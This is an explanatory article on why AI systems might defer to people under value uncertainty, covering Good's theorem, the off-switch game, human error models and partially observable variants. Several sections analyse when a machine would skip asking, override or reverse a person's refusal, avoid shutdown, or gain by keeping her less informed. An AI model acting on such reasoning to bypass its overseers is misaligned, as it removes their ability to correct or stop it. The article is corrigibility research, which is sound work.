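# Questions about values that people cannot answer reliably, and the limits of deferring by asking

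## Why uncertainty about values gives a machine a reason to ask

In research on artificial intelligence, deference means that a machine leaves a decision to a person. The machine proposes an action, waits, and does what the person chooses. Researchers became interested in deference because nobody knows how to write down everything that people value, and a machine built to pursue a written objective will pursue it even where the objective is wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

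One proposed remedy is to design the machine to serve a person's actual values, the *true objective*, without telling it what they are. The machine works with a probability distribution over what those values might be. It can therefore gain from a *query*, which is any question it asks a person, including a request for approval, if it treats the answer as evidence about the true objective. Some researchers draw the hopeful conclusion that a machine that is unsure about values will let people correct it and even switch it off, because a correction gives it information.

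The argument for deference depends on how reliable people's answers are. People face questions about plans they cannot inspect, consequences they cannot work out and outcomes on which they have no view, and they usually answer anyway. The argument rests on a theorem about information and a very small game, and one has to understand both to see how much of it still holds given such answers.

### Free information

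In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability calculated from more evidence to one calculated from less, when each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied with a proof in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces its forerunners. Leonard Savage had printed a version in 1954, Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left one in a manuscript published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

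Good's reply was that more evidence makes for better decisions by the agent's own lights. Suppose an agent must pick one act *a* and does not know which hypothesis *H* is true. Each act has a utility u(a, H) under each hypothesis, and its expected utility is the average of these, weighted by probability. Choosing now is worth

max over a of Σ_H P(H) · u(a, H).

If the agent first makes an observation with possible results *E*, and chooses afterwards, its prospects are worth

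Σ_E P(E) · [max over a of Σ_H P(H | E) · u(a, H)].

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and the difference between them is the *value of information*. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for every possible result of the observation, while an agent that looks first can fit the act to the result, or still pick the same act every time if that is best. In *Don’t Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the second agent to a government that gives each state the tax regime that suits it best, instead of imposing one regime on the whole country. Total income cannot be lower as a result, and it is higher unless a single regime was already best in every state.

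Their other illustration is a bet. A gambler can stake a dollar on a horse at even odds and thinks the horse has a 60% chance, so the bet is worth 20 cents. A tipster offers a free forecast. Say that the tipster forecasts a win 60% of the time, that the horse wins in 80% of those cases, and that it wins in 30% of the others. Betting only after a favourable tip is then worth 36 cents. The tipster need not be any good for the theorem to hold. If the forecasts have no connection with the race, the gambler ignores them, bets, and still has a prospect worth 20 cents. (All this is in expectation; on the day, a tip can mislead.)

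The gambler would lose this protection by promising to follow the tips. Obeying the worthless tipster means betting 60% of the time on a prospect worth 20 cents, for an average of 12 cents. Good's theorem covers *consulting*, which is asking and then acting on one's own updated estimate, even if that goes against the answer. It does not cover *binding deference*, which is asking and then doing what the answer says, whatever one's own estimate.

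It also has conditions, and a machine that questions a person may not meet them. One is that the observation must be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means that it takes no money or time and loses no opportunity. Most queries don't meet this condition, since somebody has to stop and read them.

The agent must also update its probabilities by conditionalization, which sets the new probability of a hypothesis to its old probability given what the agent has learned, and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. It must be certain in advance that it will do both. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that real machines will meet this standard. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and any physical system has some chance of malfunction. If that chance is above zero, there are situations in which an agent expects to do better by refusing free information.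 Neth leaves open how common these situations are.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure. An unmarked clock has one hand and sixty possible positions, and a glance narrows the hand down to its true position and the two neighbouring ones. The agent may pay 60 cents to bet on odd or even, and receives a dollar if it is right. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so the agent knows beforehand that looking will cost it 60 cents. This happens because the possible observations overlap and the agent cannot tell which one it has made. A person's yes and no are normally easy to tell apart. A half-heard yes is not a problem in principle either, because Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), extended Good's proof to agents whose evidence is itself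 uncertain.

For questions about values, the most important condition is that asking must not change the values being asked about. Asking a traveller whether she would like the expensive hotel, for example, may well change what she would like. Neth notes that a machine's proposal might change the person's preferences in this way, but sets the complication aside.

### Assistance games

Good's theorem concerns one agent observing a passive world. When the evidence comes from a person, she has her own reasons for answering as she does, and a model of asking has to include them. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share one payoff, set by the person's values, and the machine must learn those values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this model as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", after an older technique that infers from someone's behaviour what reward they are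 pursuing.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a parameter θ, which determines the reward for each combination of state and actions. The person observes θ, but the machine has only a prior distribution over it. At every step both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_person, a_machine; θ). The machine learns about the person's tastes without adopting them. For example, after learning from watching her in the mornings that she likes coffee, it brings her coffee rather than seeking coffee for itself.

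Because the person and the machine share the same payoff, the person gains by teaching the machine what she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a machine that assumed she was simply acting on her tastes would infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own work, but the machine infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her choice tells the machine about her tastes, but what it conveys depends on how the machine interprets it.

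The definition also makes the strong assumption that the person observes θ before play begins, so she knows the true objective completely and only the machine is uncertain about it. With this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could prove that the machine needs to track only the current state and its own beliefs about θ. The assumption is natural for coffee and paperclips, but much less so for a choice between two energy policies whose effects will play out over a century.

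### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the simplest assistance game about deference. A machine is considering an action worth U to a person, compared with doing nothing. The machine does not know U but has a probability distribution over it. It moves first, and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

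| Machine's move | Payoff if the person would approve | Payoff if the person would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait for the person | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game applies to any decision a machine could hand to a person, not just whether to switch the machine off.

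Write π(U) for the probability that the person approves when the action is worth U. The machine's incentive to wait is the expected payoff of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Now suppose that the person is rational, in the sense that she approves exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting then yields U whenever U is positive and zero otherwise. That is at least as good as U in every case and at least as good as zero in every case, so its average cannot fall below the average of either. This is the first half of Theorem 1 in the paper: with a rational person, Δ ≥ 0. The second half is that Δ is strictly positive if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. In that event waiting is the uniquely best move. Under the same assumption the incentive also has a more readable form,

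Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

If a machine would otherwise act, the benefit of asking is the harm avoided when the person refuses, and if it would otherwise stop, the benefit is the good that results when she approves.

Suppose a machine can take an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine asks a person who always judges rightly, she approves the action in the good cases and refuses it in the bad ones, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The gain of 3 over acting at once is the expected harm that her refusals prevent. Neth takes a continuous case from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which a machine may book a hotel whose value to the traveller is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking outright has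 an expected value of 10, and asking first has an expected value of 18.

Confidence shrinks the incentive to ask but does not remove it. If the action above is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5. The machine still does better to ask, as long as asking lowers the value by less than 0.5. As the machine's belief settles on one value, Δ falls to zero and the reason to wait disappears. This is a difficulty for any machine that keeps learning from the answers it gets.

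Making a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants can preserve its incentive to defer, but can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this effect for a machine that receives a noisy indication of its customer's preferences. The machine produced the most value on average when the spread of its beliefs matched that of a correct Bayesian update. The loss from extra uncertainty was larger when the machine had more actions to choose among.

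Theorem 1 has held up when other researchers have rebuilt the model. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine uses a machine-learning model to estimate the person's utilities from her signals, and it still never disables the switch if she is fully rational. The dispute is over the premise that the person is rational.

### The premise that carries the result

Suppose the person's choice has no connection with U, so she approves with some fixed probability *p* whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth p · E[U], which cannot exceed the better of acting, worth E[U], and stopping, worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning that sometimes cuts the power. A machine that models her this way, as an event in the environment, has no positive incentive to leave her the switch.

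In the example, if the person approves at random 70% of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than the 4 from acting at once. The perfect judge also approved 70% of the time, but waiting for her was worth 7 because she approved only the good actions. An observer who counted only approvals and refusals could not tell the two people apart. An *informative answer* is one whose probability depends on the true objective, so hearing it should change beliefs about that objective.

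In this game, waiting commits the machine to doing what the person chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem on the value of information. Neth objects that the analogy fails once answers can mislead. A machine that only consulted the random approver would learn nothing from her and act anyway, and its expected value would still be 4, so the loss of 1.2 comes from obeying her. With a perfect judge, consulting and obeying would lead to the same action, because the machine would never find reason to overrule her. The theorem therefore supports consulting a person under quite weak assumptions about her, but the support for obeying her comes from her reliability.

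Real people fall between the perfect judge and the lightning bolt, and a machine needs a *human error model*, an assumption about how likely each answer is given the person's true values. In the most common one, the *Boltzmann-rational* model, a person picks better options more often and errs mostly when options are close in value. For a choice between approving an action worth U and refusing it,

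π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures noise. As Wängberg and colleagues note, the formula becomes the perfectly rational rule as β approaches zero and a coin flip as β grows without limit. Many other papers invert the parameter, so that a high β means a reliable person. With β at 10 in the formula used here, the person approves an action worth 1 about 52% of the time, an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and an action worth 50 more than 99% of the time. The level of β at which waiting starts to do more harm than good depends on how sure the machine already is.

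The formula describes someone who perceives U somewhat inaccurately, so most of her mistakes do little harm. If an action would do harm equal to ten times β, she has about one chance in 22,000 of approving it under the formula. This fits a shopper hesitating between two similar kettles, but not a patient who has never heard of a drug's fatal side effect. The patient's chance of agreeing does not fall as the danger grows, because she does not know about it.

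### Four ways an answer can fail to inform

A machine can receive a wrong answer even when the person's judgement is sound. Neth mentions a noisy channel on which the machine mistakes a yes for a no, and a person who lies about what she wants. The harder cases are those in which the error occurs earlier, while the person is forming her judgement.

A person may reason correctly but lack the relevant facts. Suppose the action in the example is worth −10 when it has a hidden defect, and she knows no more about the defect than the machine does. She too values the action at 4 on average, so she approves it every time. Waiting for her answer is therefore worth 4, and the machine gains nothing by asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows that when the machine sees more than the person does, it may even avoid shutdown, although she is perfectly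 rational.

A person may see everything and still be unable to work out what it implies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The toddler can see out of the window but cannot tell a driving fault from a normal turn. Adults face the same limit with stock trades decided in milliseconds, an example from Wängberg and colleagues. Disclosing more would help if a defect were hidden, but it does little here. The person needs time or help with the reasoning, and that help may have to come from the machine whose plan she is judging.

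She may also have no settled preference about the outcome. Wängberg and colleagues list inconsistent preferences alongside slow processing as causes of wrong decisions, but a slow thinker still has a right answer that she fails to reach. If she has no preference, there is no U for π(U) to depend on, and no standard for calling her decision an error. The assistance game excludes this case by assuming that she observes θ at the start. She may still say yes or no if someone asks, and a machine that uses the Boltzmann formula will treat her reply as noisy evidence about a utility that does not exist.

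Finally, the asker may influence the answer. Even if she has the facts, the understanding and perhaps a settled view, the way the machine frames its request may sway her. The approval probability π then depends on the machine's choice of question as well as on U. If some wording secures a yes whatever the value of U, waiting is worth 4 in the example, the same as acting without her, even though the record shows that she was consulted and agreed. If the request also changes what she wants, U itself changes, which violates the condition in Good's proof that an observation must not alter what is observed.

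## How much error an answer can carry before deferring does harm

Most people who judge a machine's plans are right some of the time. Whether the machine should obey such a person depends on how often she is right and on how well the machine would do without her. For a single decision the calculation is short. Take the action that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, so that acting at once is worth 4. Suppose that the person gives the right verdict with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, and that the machine knows *q*. (A real machine would have to estimate it, which is a harder problem.)

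### Obeying a fallible judge, or only listening to her

Under binding deference, the machine gains 10 when the action is good and she approves it. It loses 10 when the action is bad and she approves it by mistake, and it gets nothing when she refuses. On average, obeying her is worth

0.7 · q · 10 − 0.3 · (1 − q) · 10 = 10q − 3.

Acting without asking the person is worth 4, and obeying her is worth more than that only if q, the probability that she is right, is above 0.7. A person who is right 60% of the time does better than chance, but obeying her is worth only 3. Her correct refusals save 1.8 on average, while her mistaken refusals of good actions lose 2.8.

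The threshold of 0.7 is also the probability that the machine would be right if it simply acted. When the possible gain and the possible loss are the same size, the person has to be right more often than the machine's own best guess. A machine that is 95% sure of its action should therefore obey only someone who is right more than 95% of the time. Unequal stakes move the threshold. In general, obeying beats acting when

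q / (1 − q) > expected good / expected harm,

where the expected good is the gain multiplied by its probability, and the expected harm is the loss multiplied by its probability. In the example the ratio is 7 to 3. If the bad outcome were worth −20, the ratio would be 7 to 6, and a person who is right 54% of the time would be good enough to obey.

A consulting machine uses the same answers differently. After each one it updates its estimate, and then acts if the action still looks worthwhile. Her approvals contribute 10q − 3 if that is positive, and her refusals contribute 7 − 10q if that is positive, so consulting is worth

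max(0, 10q − 3) + max(0, 7 − 10q).

| q | Value of obeying | Value of consulting | What the consulting machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 | 6 | The opposite of what she tells it |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Acts whatever she answers |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4 | Acts whatever she answers |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 | What she tells it |
| 1.0 | 7 | 7 | What she tells it |

At q = 0.6, a refusal lowers the machine's probability that the action is good from 0.70 to about 0.61. That still favours acting, so the machine acts anyway and gains nothing by asking. At q = 0.1, the person is wrong so reliably that her answers are useful again. Her refusal raises the probability to about 0.95, so the machine acts.

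Consulting is always worth at least as much as obeying here, because the consulting machine can follow her answer, ignore it or reverse it.

### What consulting leaves to the person

Good's theorem applies only to a machine that consults a person and then decides for itself, so the person has no authority over it. If she refuses, the machine stops only if, after taking her refusal into account, it expects the action to do more harm than good.

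This may be hard to notice from outside. At q = 0.9 the consulting machine honours every refusal, so the person could reasonably believe that she is in charge. But her refusals would stop working if the machine later lowered its estimate of her to q = 0.6, or became much more confident in its plans, even though she had changed nothing.

An explicit command does not change this by itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the person sends the machine her command to shut down together with her preferences. The machine's objective is still to realise her preferences as fully as possible, so whether it obeys depends on how much weight obedience has among them.

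The comparison between consulting and obeying also relies on the machine's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the machine assigns the action a 0.7 probability of being good when the true figure is 0.4. With a judge who is right 60% of the time, the consulting machine acts even when she refuses. Acting is really worth −2, while obeying her would have been worth 0. A designer who distrusts the machine's estimates may therefore want binding deference, but the machine's own calculation does not include that reason and still values obeying her at 1 less than consulting her.

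### When asking has a price

Let *c* be the cost of putting the question, for example the value of the time it takes someone to study the plan. Obeying is now worth 10q − 3 − c, so it beats acting only if

q > 0.7 + c/10.

With a cost of 1, the person has to be right more than 80% of the time. With a cost of 3, a person who is always right only breaks even. Consulting her is worth the cost when q is above the same threshold, or when q is below 0.3 − c/10 and the machine can gain by reversing her answers. Between these two thresholds, her answer is worth less than it costs.

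The cost of communicating matters most to a machine that is already confident. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model a person who sends the machine a set of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. Each message has a cost, and deferring takes one extra message. They show that a machine with no uncertainty about her utilities never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. It already knows what she would choose, so it would be indifferent to deferring if messages had no cost, and any cost makes deferring the worse option.

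They conclude that a person who values the off switch should not penalise the machine for messaging her. This is sound advice about penalties that a designer adds, but messages still take up her time. That is a real loss to her, and a machine serving her interests ought to count it. If it ignored that loss, it would ask too often.

### Which mistakes do the damage

A single accuracy figure hides the difference between refusing good actions and approving bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to wait in a second form that brings the difference out, where π(U) is again the probability that the person approves an action worth U:

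Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[U · π(U)] }.

The first expression compares waiting with acting, and the second compares it with switching off. If the machine would otherwise act, only her refusals change what happens, so her mistaken approvals do no additional harm. If it would otherwise switch off, only her approvals change what happens.

This form also shows that when the machine is certain of U, even a small chance that the person errs gives it a reason not to wait. Suppose it knows that the action is worth 10 and that she approves such actions 99% of the time. Waiting then loses 0.1 on average, with no possible benefit to offset the loss. A machine that is certain about the person's values is at best indifferent to waiting for her, and only if she never errs.

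Wängberg and colleagues separate the two kinds of mistake. They let the machine hold any distribution of beliefs about U, and describe the decision with five numbers: the probability *p* that the action is good, its average gain *g* if good, its average loss *l* if bad, and the person's accuracy on good actions and on bad ones. Waiting is worth

p · (accuracy on good) · g − (1 − p) · (1 − accuracy on bad) · l.

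If accuracy is the same, q, on good and harmful actions, the running example gives 7q − 3(1 − q), which is again 10q − 3. If the bad outcome is instead worth −20, acting at once is worth 1. A person who approves everything is right 70% of the time, and waiting for her is also worth 1. Another person stops every harmful action but refuses three in seven good ones. She is also right 70% of the time, but waiting for her is worth 4. Accuracy alone would rate the two equally, although only the second is useful as a safeguard.

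The five numbers are enough only if the person's error rate is the same for large and small gains and losses. Suppose good actions are worth either 1 or 19, equally often, and she approves all of the large ones but only half of the small ones. Her accuracy on good actions is 75% and their average value is 10, so the formula gives 7.5. She actually secures 9.75, because she errs only when little is at stake. The formula understates the value secured by people who err less when more is at stake, as in the Boltzmann-rational model, and overstates it for people who fail mainly on the largest decisions.

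Wängberg and colleagues fit the person into standard game theory by representing her mistakes as the choices of a rational agent who wants the opposite of what she wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli and his co-authors, raises two other objections to this approach, that it is counterintuitive and that the machine in such a model never learns her preferences. The first objection doesn't change the arithmetic, because with two options a wrong choice is the same choice whatever the reason for it. The second is more serious for a machine that will meet the same person again.

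### The machine's confidence against the person's reliability

Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper deals with a person whose chance of approving rises or falls with the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

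The variance σ² measures the machine's uncertainty. The slope of the approval curve, π′(U), is how much her probability of approving rises as the action gets slightly better, and E[π′(U)] is the average slope over the machine's probability distribution for U. |μ| measures how strongly the machine leans towards acting or stopping. C is the event that she overrules it, by refusing when μ is positive or approving when μ is negative.

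The formula follows from the second form of Δ above. For a normally distributed U, the average of U · f(U) equals μ times the average of f plus σ² times the average slope of f. When μ is positive, the smaller of the two expressions is E[−U(1 − π(U))], and this rule gives −μ times the probability that she refuses, plus σ² times the average slope of π. When μ is negative, the smaller is E[U · π(U)], and the rule gives −|μ| times the probability that she approves, plus the same slope term.

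The term |μ| · Pr(C) is what the machine would expect to lose by waiting if her corrections were random and unrelated to U. The other term is what it gains because her corrections depend on U. Waiting helps when the gain is larger than the loss. If the average slope is negative, so that on the whole she approves worse actions more readily, waiting never helps. If μ is zero, the machine has no leaning for her to overrule, and waiting does no harm unless that slope is negative.

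Suppose that μ is 4 and that the person perceives the value of an action with a bell-curve error whose standard deviation is 12. She approves the action whenever its value looks positive to her. If the machine's own belief has a standard deviation of 9, the gain term is about 2.1 and the loss term about 1.6, so waiting is worth roughly 0.5 more than acting. If the standard deviation of the machine's belief is 5 instead, the loss term is still about 1.5, but the gain term falls to about 0.7, so waiting is worth roughly 0.8 less than acting. The person is as good a judge as before and overrules the machine almost as often, but the machine is now certain enough that her errors lose more than her corrections gain.

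The car taking a toddler to preschool is an extreme case. There is almost no uncertainty about whether it should drive there safely, so σ² is small. The child presses buttons for reasons that have little to do with the driving, so the slope is almost flat, and the gain term is close to zero. The loss term is the value of the trip multiplied by the chance that the child presses the switch. If the trip is worth 10 and the child presses the switch on half of all trips, showing it to her loses about 5 in expected value per trip.

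For a Boltzmann-rational person, the average slope is E[π(U)(1 − π(U))]/β. It shrinks when β is large, because her answers are then mostly noise, and also when her answers are predictable. For example, someone who approves almost everything seldom overrules a machine that would otherwise act, so both terms are small. The machine loses little by asking her and gains little information from her answer.

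Normal distributions are convenient here, and they fit poorly when an action is either fine or disastrous. The general pattern survives other assumptions, however. In the signalling version of the game, the person's noise affects both the choices from which the machine learns her utilities and her later decision at the switch. A machine with no uncertainty never defers to a noisy person, and when there is both noise and uncertainty the outcome depends on their sizes. (The paper also covers a person who cannot rank the two options at all.)

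Benavoli and his co-authors ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine received 30 noisy choices generated from a random utility function and estimated the utilities by four methods. A machine that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Their theorem that a machine with no uncertainty never defers to a noisy person already guaranteed this result. The three methods that kept track of uncertainty led to similar decisions, even though some only roughly approximated the correct calculation. They conclude that designers should not build such machines on models that ignore uncertainty. The machine also had the correct noise level for the simulated person, so the experiment gives no evidence about machines that have the wrong one.

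### Handing over decisions without copying opinions

The threshold for q and Theorem 2 both concern one decision with known stakes. Leaving every decision to someone requires more. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose a standard for deferring to any expert, whether a person, a body of evidence or an objective chance. Under this standard, deferring to an expert means preferring to make every decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney.

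More exactly, take any set of options, and let the rule S be to choose whichever option has the highest expected utility by her probabilities. One defers to her if, by one's own probabilities,

E[S] ≥ E[O] for every option O in the set,

and if this holds for every such set. The utilities belong to the one who defers. In an assistance game they are also the person's own, so a machine can apply the test to her.

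Dorst and colleagues describe a case in which one can defer to an expert without copying her confidence. On the older view, which philosophers call Reflection, anyone who learns that the expert is 60% confident of something should become 60% confident too. In Dorst and colleagues' case, there are four equally likely situations, and a claim is true in the first two. In the first situation the expert is certain that the claim is true, in the fourth she is certain that it is false, and in the second and third she is 60% confident of it. Someone who hears "60%" learns only that the situation is the second or the third, and so should be 50% confident.

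Suppose a bet on the claim costs 55 cents and pays a dollar. Someone deciding alone thinks the claim is 50% likely, so they decline and gain nothing. If they let the expert decide, she bets in the first three situations, for an average gain of 8.75 cents. If they instead hear her opinion, update on it and bet only when she is certain, the average gain rises to 11.25 cents. So even when an expert passes the test for binding deference, consulting her can be worth more than letting her decide.

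Copying an expert's confidence is also a mistake when she doubts that she is an expert. Suppose exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, and she is 90% confident of *a* whenever *a* is true and 80% confident of *b* whenever *b* is true. Someone who thinks *a* and *b* equally likely would gladly let her bet for him. But if he learns that she is 90% confident of *a*, he should become certain of it, because she has that opinion only when *a* is true.

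One repair to the copying principle is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive, because it allows deference to an expert who gives only a 20% probability to whichever of *a* and *b* is true. Anyone who let her choose for them between even bets on *a* and *b* would lose every time.

Their own standard is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust: if one learns that her estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, one's own estimate should be at least *t* too. It is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, and they count a very wide class of measures as reasonable.

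The breadth of that class matters for anyone who wants to measure human reliability with one score. A common choice is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth. Dorst and colleagues construct an expert whom a person expects to have a better Brier score than their own on every proposition. Yet in some cases the expert is 90% confident of a claim that is true only 80% of the time. If she were offered a bet in those cases that costs 85 cents and returns a dollar when the claim is true, she would accept it and lose money on average. The person would have declined the bet if they had decided for themselves.

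Overconfidence of this kind can disqualify even a very accurate judge. Suppose the person who is right 90% of the time is also certain of every verdict. For the original action, obeying her is worth 6, compared with 4 for acting. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10, she still approves just as often because she is certain. Her rare mistakes then lower the value of obeying her to −23.7, while switching off is worth 0. She would have refused if she had known her own error rate. The machine should obey her in the first case and switch off in the second, so by their standard she does not qualify for deference in general.

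### Trust on some questions and not on others

Most experts fail the general test because it covers every decision. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, to whom people defer about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They therefore define a local version of their standard, in which deferring to a person on a question means being willing to let her opinions settle any decision whose outcome depends only on the answer.

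A person can meet this condition on some questions and fail it on others. Dorst and colleagues prove that trusting someone's estimate of a particular quantity is equivalent to expecting it to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure. They also show that deferring to her decisions on a question implies trusting her estimates on it, but they only conjecture the converse, so the mathematics is less complete here than in the general case.

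The main difficulty for a machine that asks people about its plans is that few plans depend on only one question. A patient may be the best judge of how much she minds nausea but a poor judge of how likely a drug is to cause it. Whether she should take the drug depends on both, so knowing how much she minds nausea is not enough to make her yes or no reliable. The machine could ask her only how bad nausea would be and combine her answer with its own forecast, but then it would be consulting her and making the decision itself. To decide well herself, she first needs the machine's information about the drug.

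## When the machine sees what the person cannot

The patient choosing a drug knows how much she minds nausea but lacks the machine's information about how likely the drug is to cause it. The original off-switch game leaves out such cases because the person in it has all the machine's information. Garber and colleagues therefore study a *partially observable off-switch game*, in which the person, the machine or both see only part of the situation. The person still reasons perfectly, so any failure comes from missing information.

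The game begins with a random draw of a state S, which determines everything relevant to the decision. The person and the machine each receive their own observation of S, and play then follows the original game. Both receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. Waiting does not change the payoff, and both players know the rules. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

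### The File Deletion Game

A person asks a machine to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The machine's code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

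| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. On version 1.0 the person faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she approves. The four cases are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The machine does best by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused because, as far as she knew, it might have been the code that crashes her computer. Legacy code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly under both policies, since she would have approved it.

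Neither policy makes full use of what her answers reveal. If the machine always asks, her refusal shows that she has version 1.0 and her approval shows that she has version 2.0. The machine could then do the opposite of what she decided when the code is legacy, running it after a refusal and dropping it after an approval, and follow her decision when the code is modern. This would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the most that anyone could achieve. The rules of the game exclude this option because waiting hands her the decision.

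All three figures assume that the machine identifies the code correctly. If it mistook one type for the other more than three times in eight, running apparent legacy code unasked would do more harm than good, and the machine should always wait. A machine that wrongly treated its identifications as always correct would still run the code.

### Who should decide

If one side in the game knows everything the other knows, it can decide, even if neither knows the full state. Garber and colleagues call an observation *redundant* if it adds nothing about the state beyond what the other side's observation gives. If the machine's observation is redundant, there is a best pair of policies in which the machine always waits, and if the person's is redundant, there is one in which the machine never waits.

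In the original off-switch game, the machine can always wait because its observation adds nothing to the person's. It never needs to ask in the earlier example of the hidden defect, where it already has any information the person's observation would provide.

In the File Deletion Game, each side has information that the other needs. One message is enough: either the person reports her version number and the machine decides alone, or the machine reports the type of code and she makes every decision herself. Both arrangements earn 2, so a designer who wants the person to decide can have the machine report to her without lowering the payoff.

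### Why better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues use a variant with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code to show that a better-informed person may receive less deference.

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, the code is harmful on average, so she refuses. She approves on version 2.0. The machine does best by always waiting, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

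Now suppose she sees the whole version number. On version 1.1, the average of −2 and +3 is positive, so she now approves. If the machine still always waited, the payoff would rise to 7/6. It can earn more, 4/3, by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B.

The machine defers less because her new information makes her a worse judge of type A code. Before, she approved type A only on version 2.0, so waiting for her decision was worth 3/3 = 1 on average, compared with (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3 for running the code without asking. Afterwards she also approves it on version 1.1, where it does harm, so waiting is worth only (−2 + 3)/3 = 1/3. Her decisions have improved overall, but the machine can tell the two types of code apart and run type A without asking her.

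Giving the machine less information can also make it wait less, and so can letting it send the person a limited number of messages. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes the machine from always waiting to almost never waiting. New information or a new message lets the machine and the person limit the action to sets of states that they could not single out before, and the best of these sets may require more waiting or less.

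The odd results do not depend on what the person infers from the machine's decision to wait. In the File Deletion Game, a person who knows the machine's policy can in principle infer from its waiting that the code is modern, but in both games she would decide the same way if she ignored such inferences. Garber and colleagues prove that giving more information to a person who ignores them can still reduce deference. It can even lower the payoff, which would give the machine a reason to keep her less informed.

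With best play on both sides, more information or communication never lowers the payoff, as in Good's theorem. The person is therefore better off in each example where the machine defers less, at least by the payoffs in the tables. Garber and colleagues still give a reason for concern. A payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about, and a machine that bypasses her to maximise it also denies her the chance to object. Their results prove that such games exist but don't establish how often they arise in practice. Finding the best pair of policies is also computationally hard in general, so real machines and people may not play optimally.

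### Feedback on what the evaluator saw

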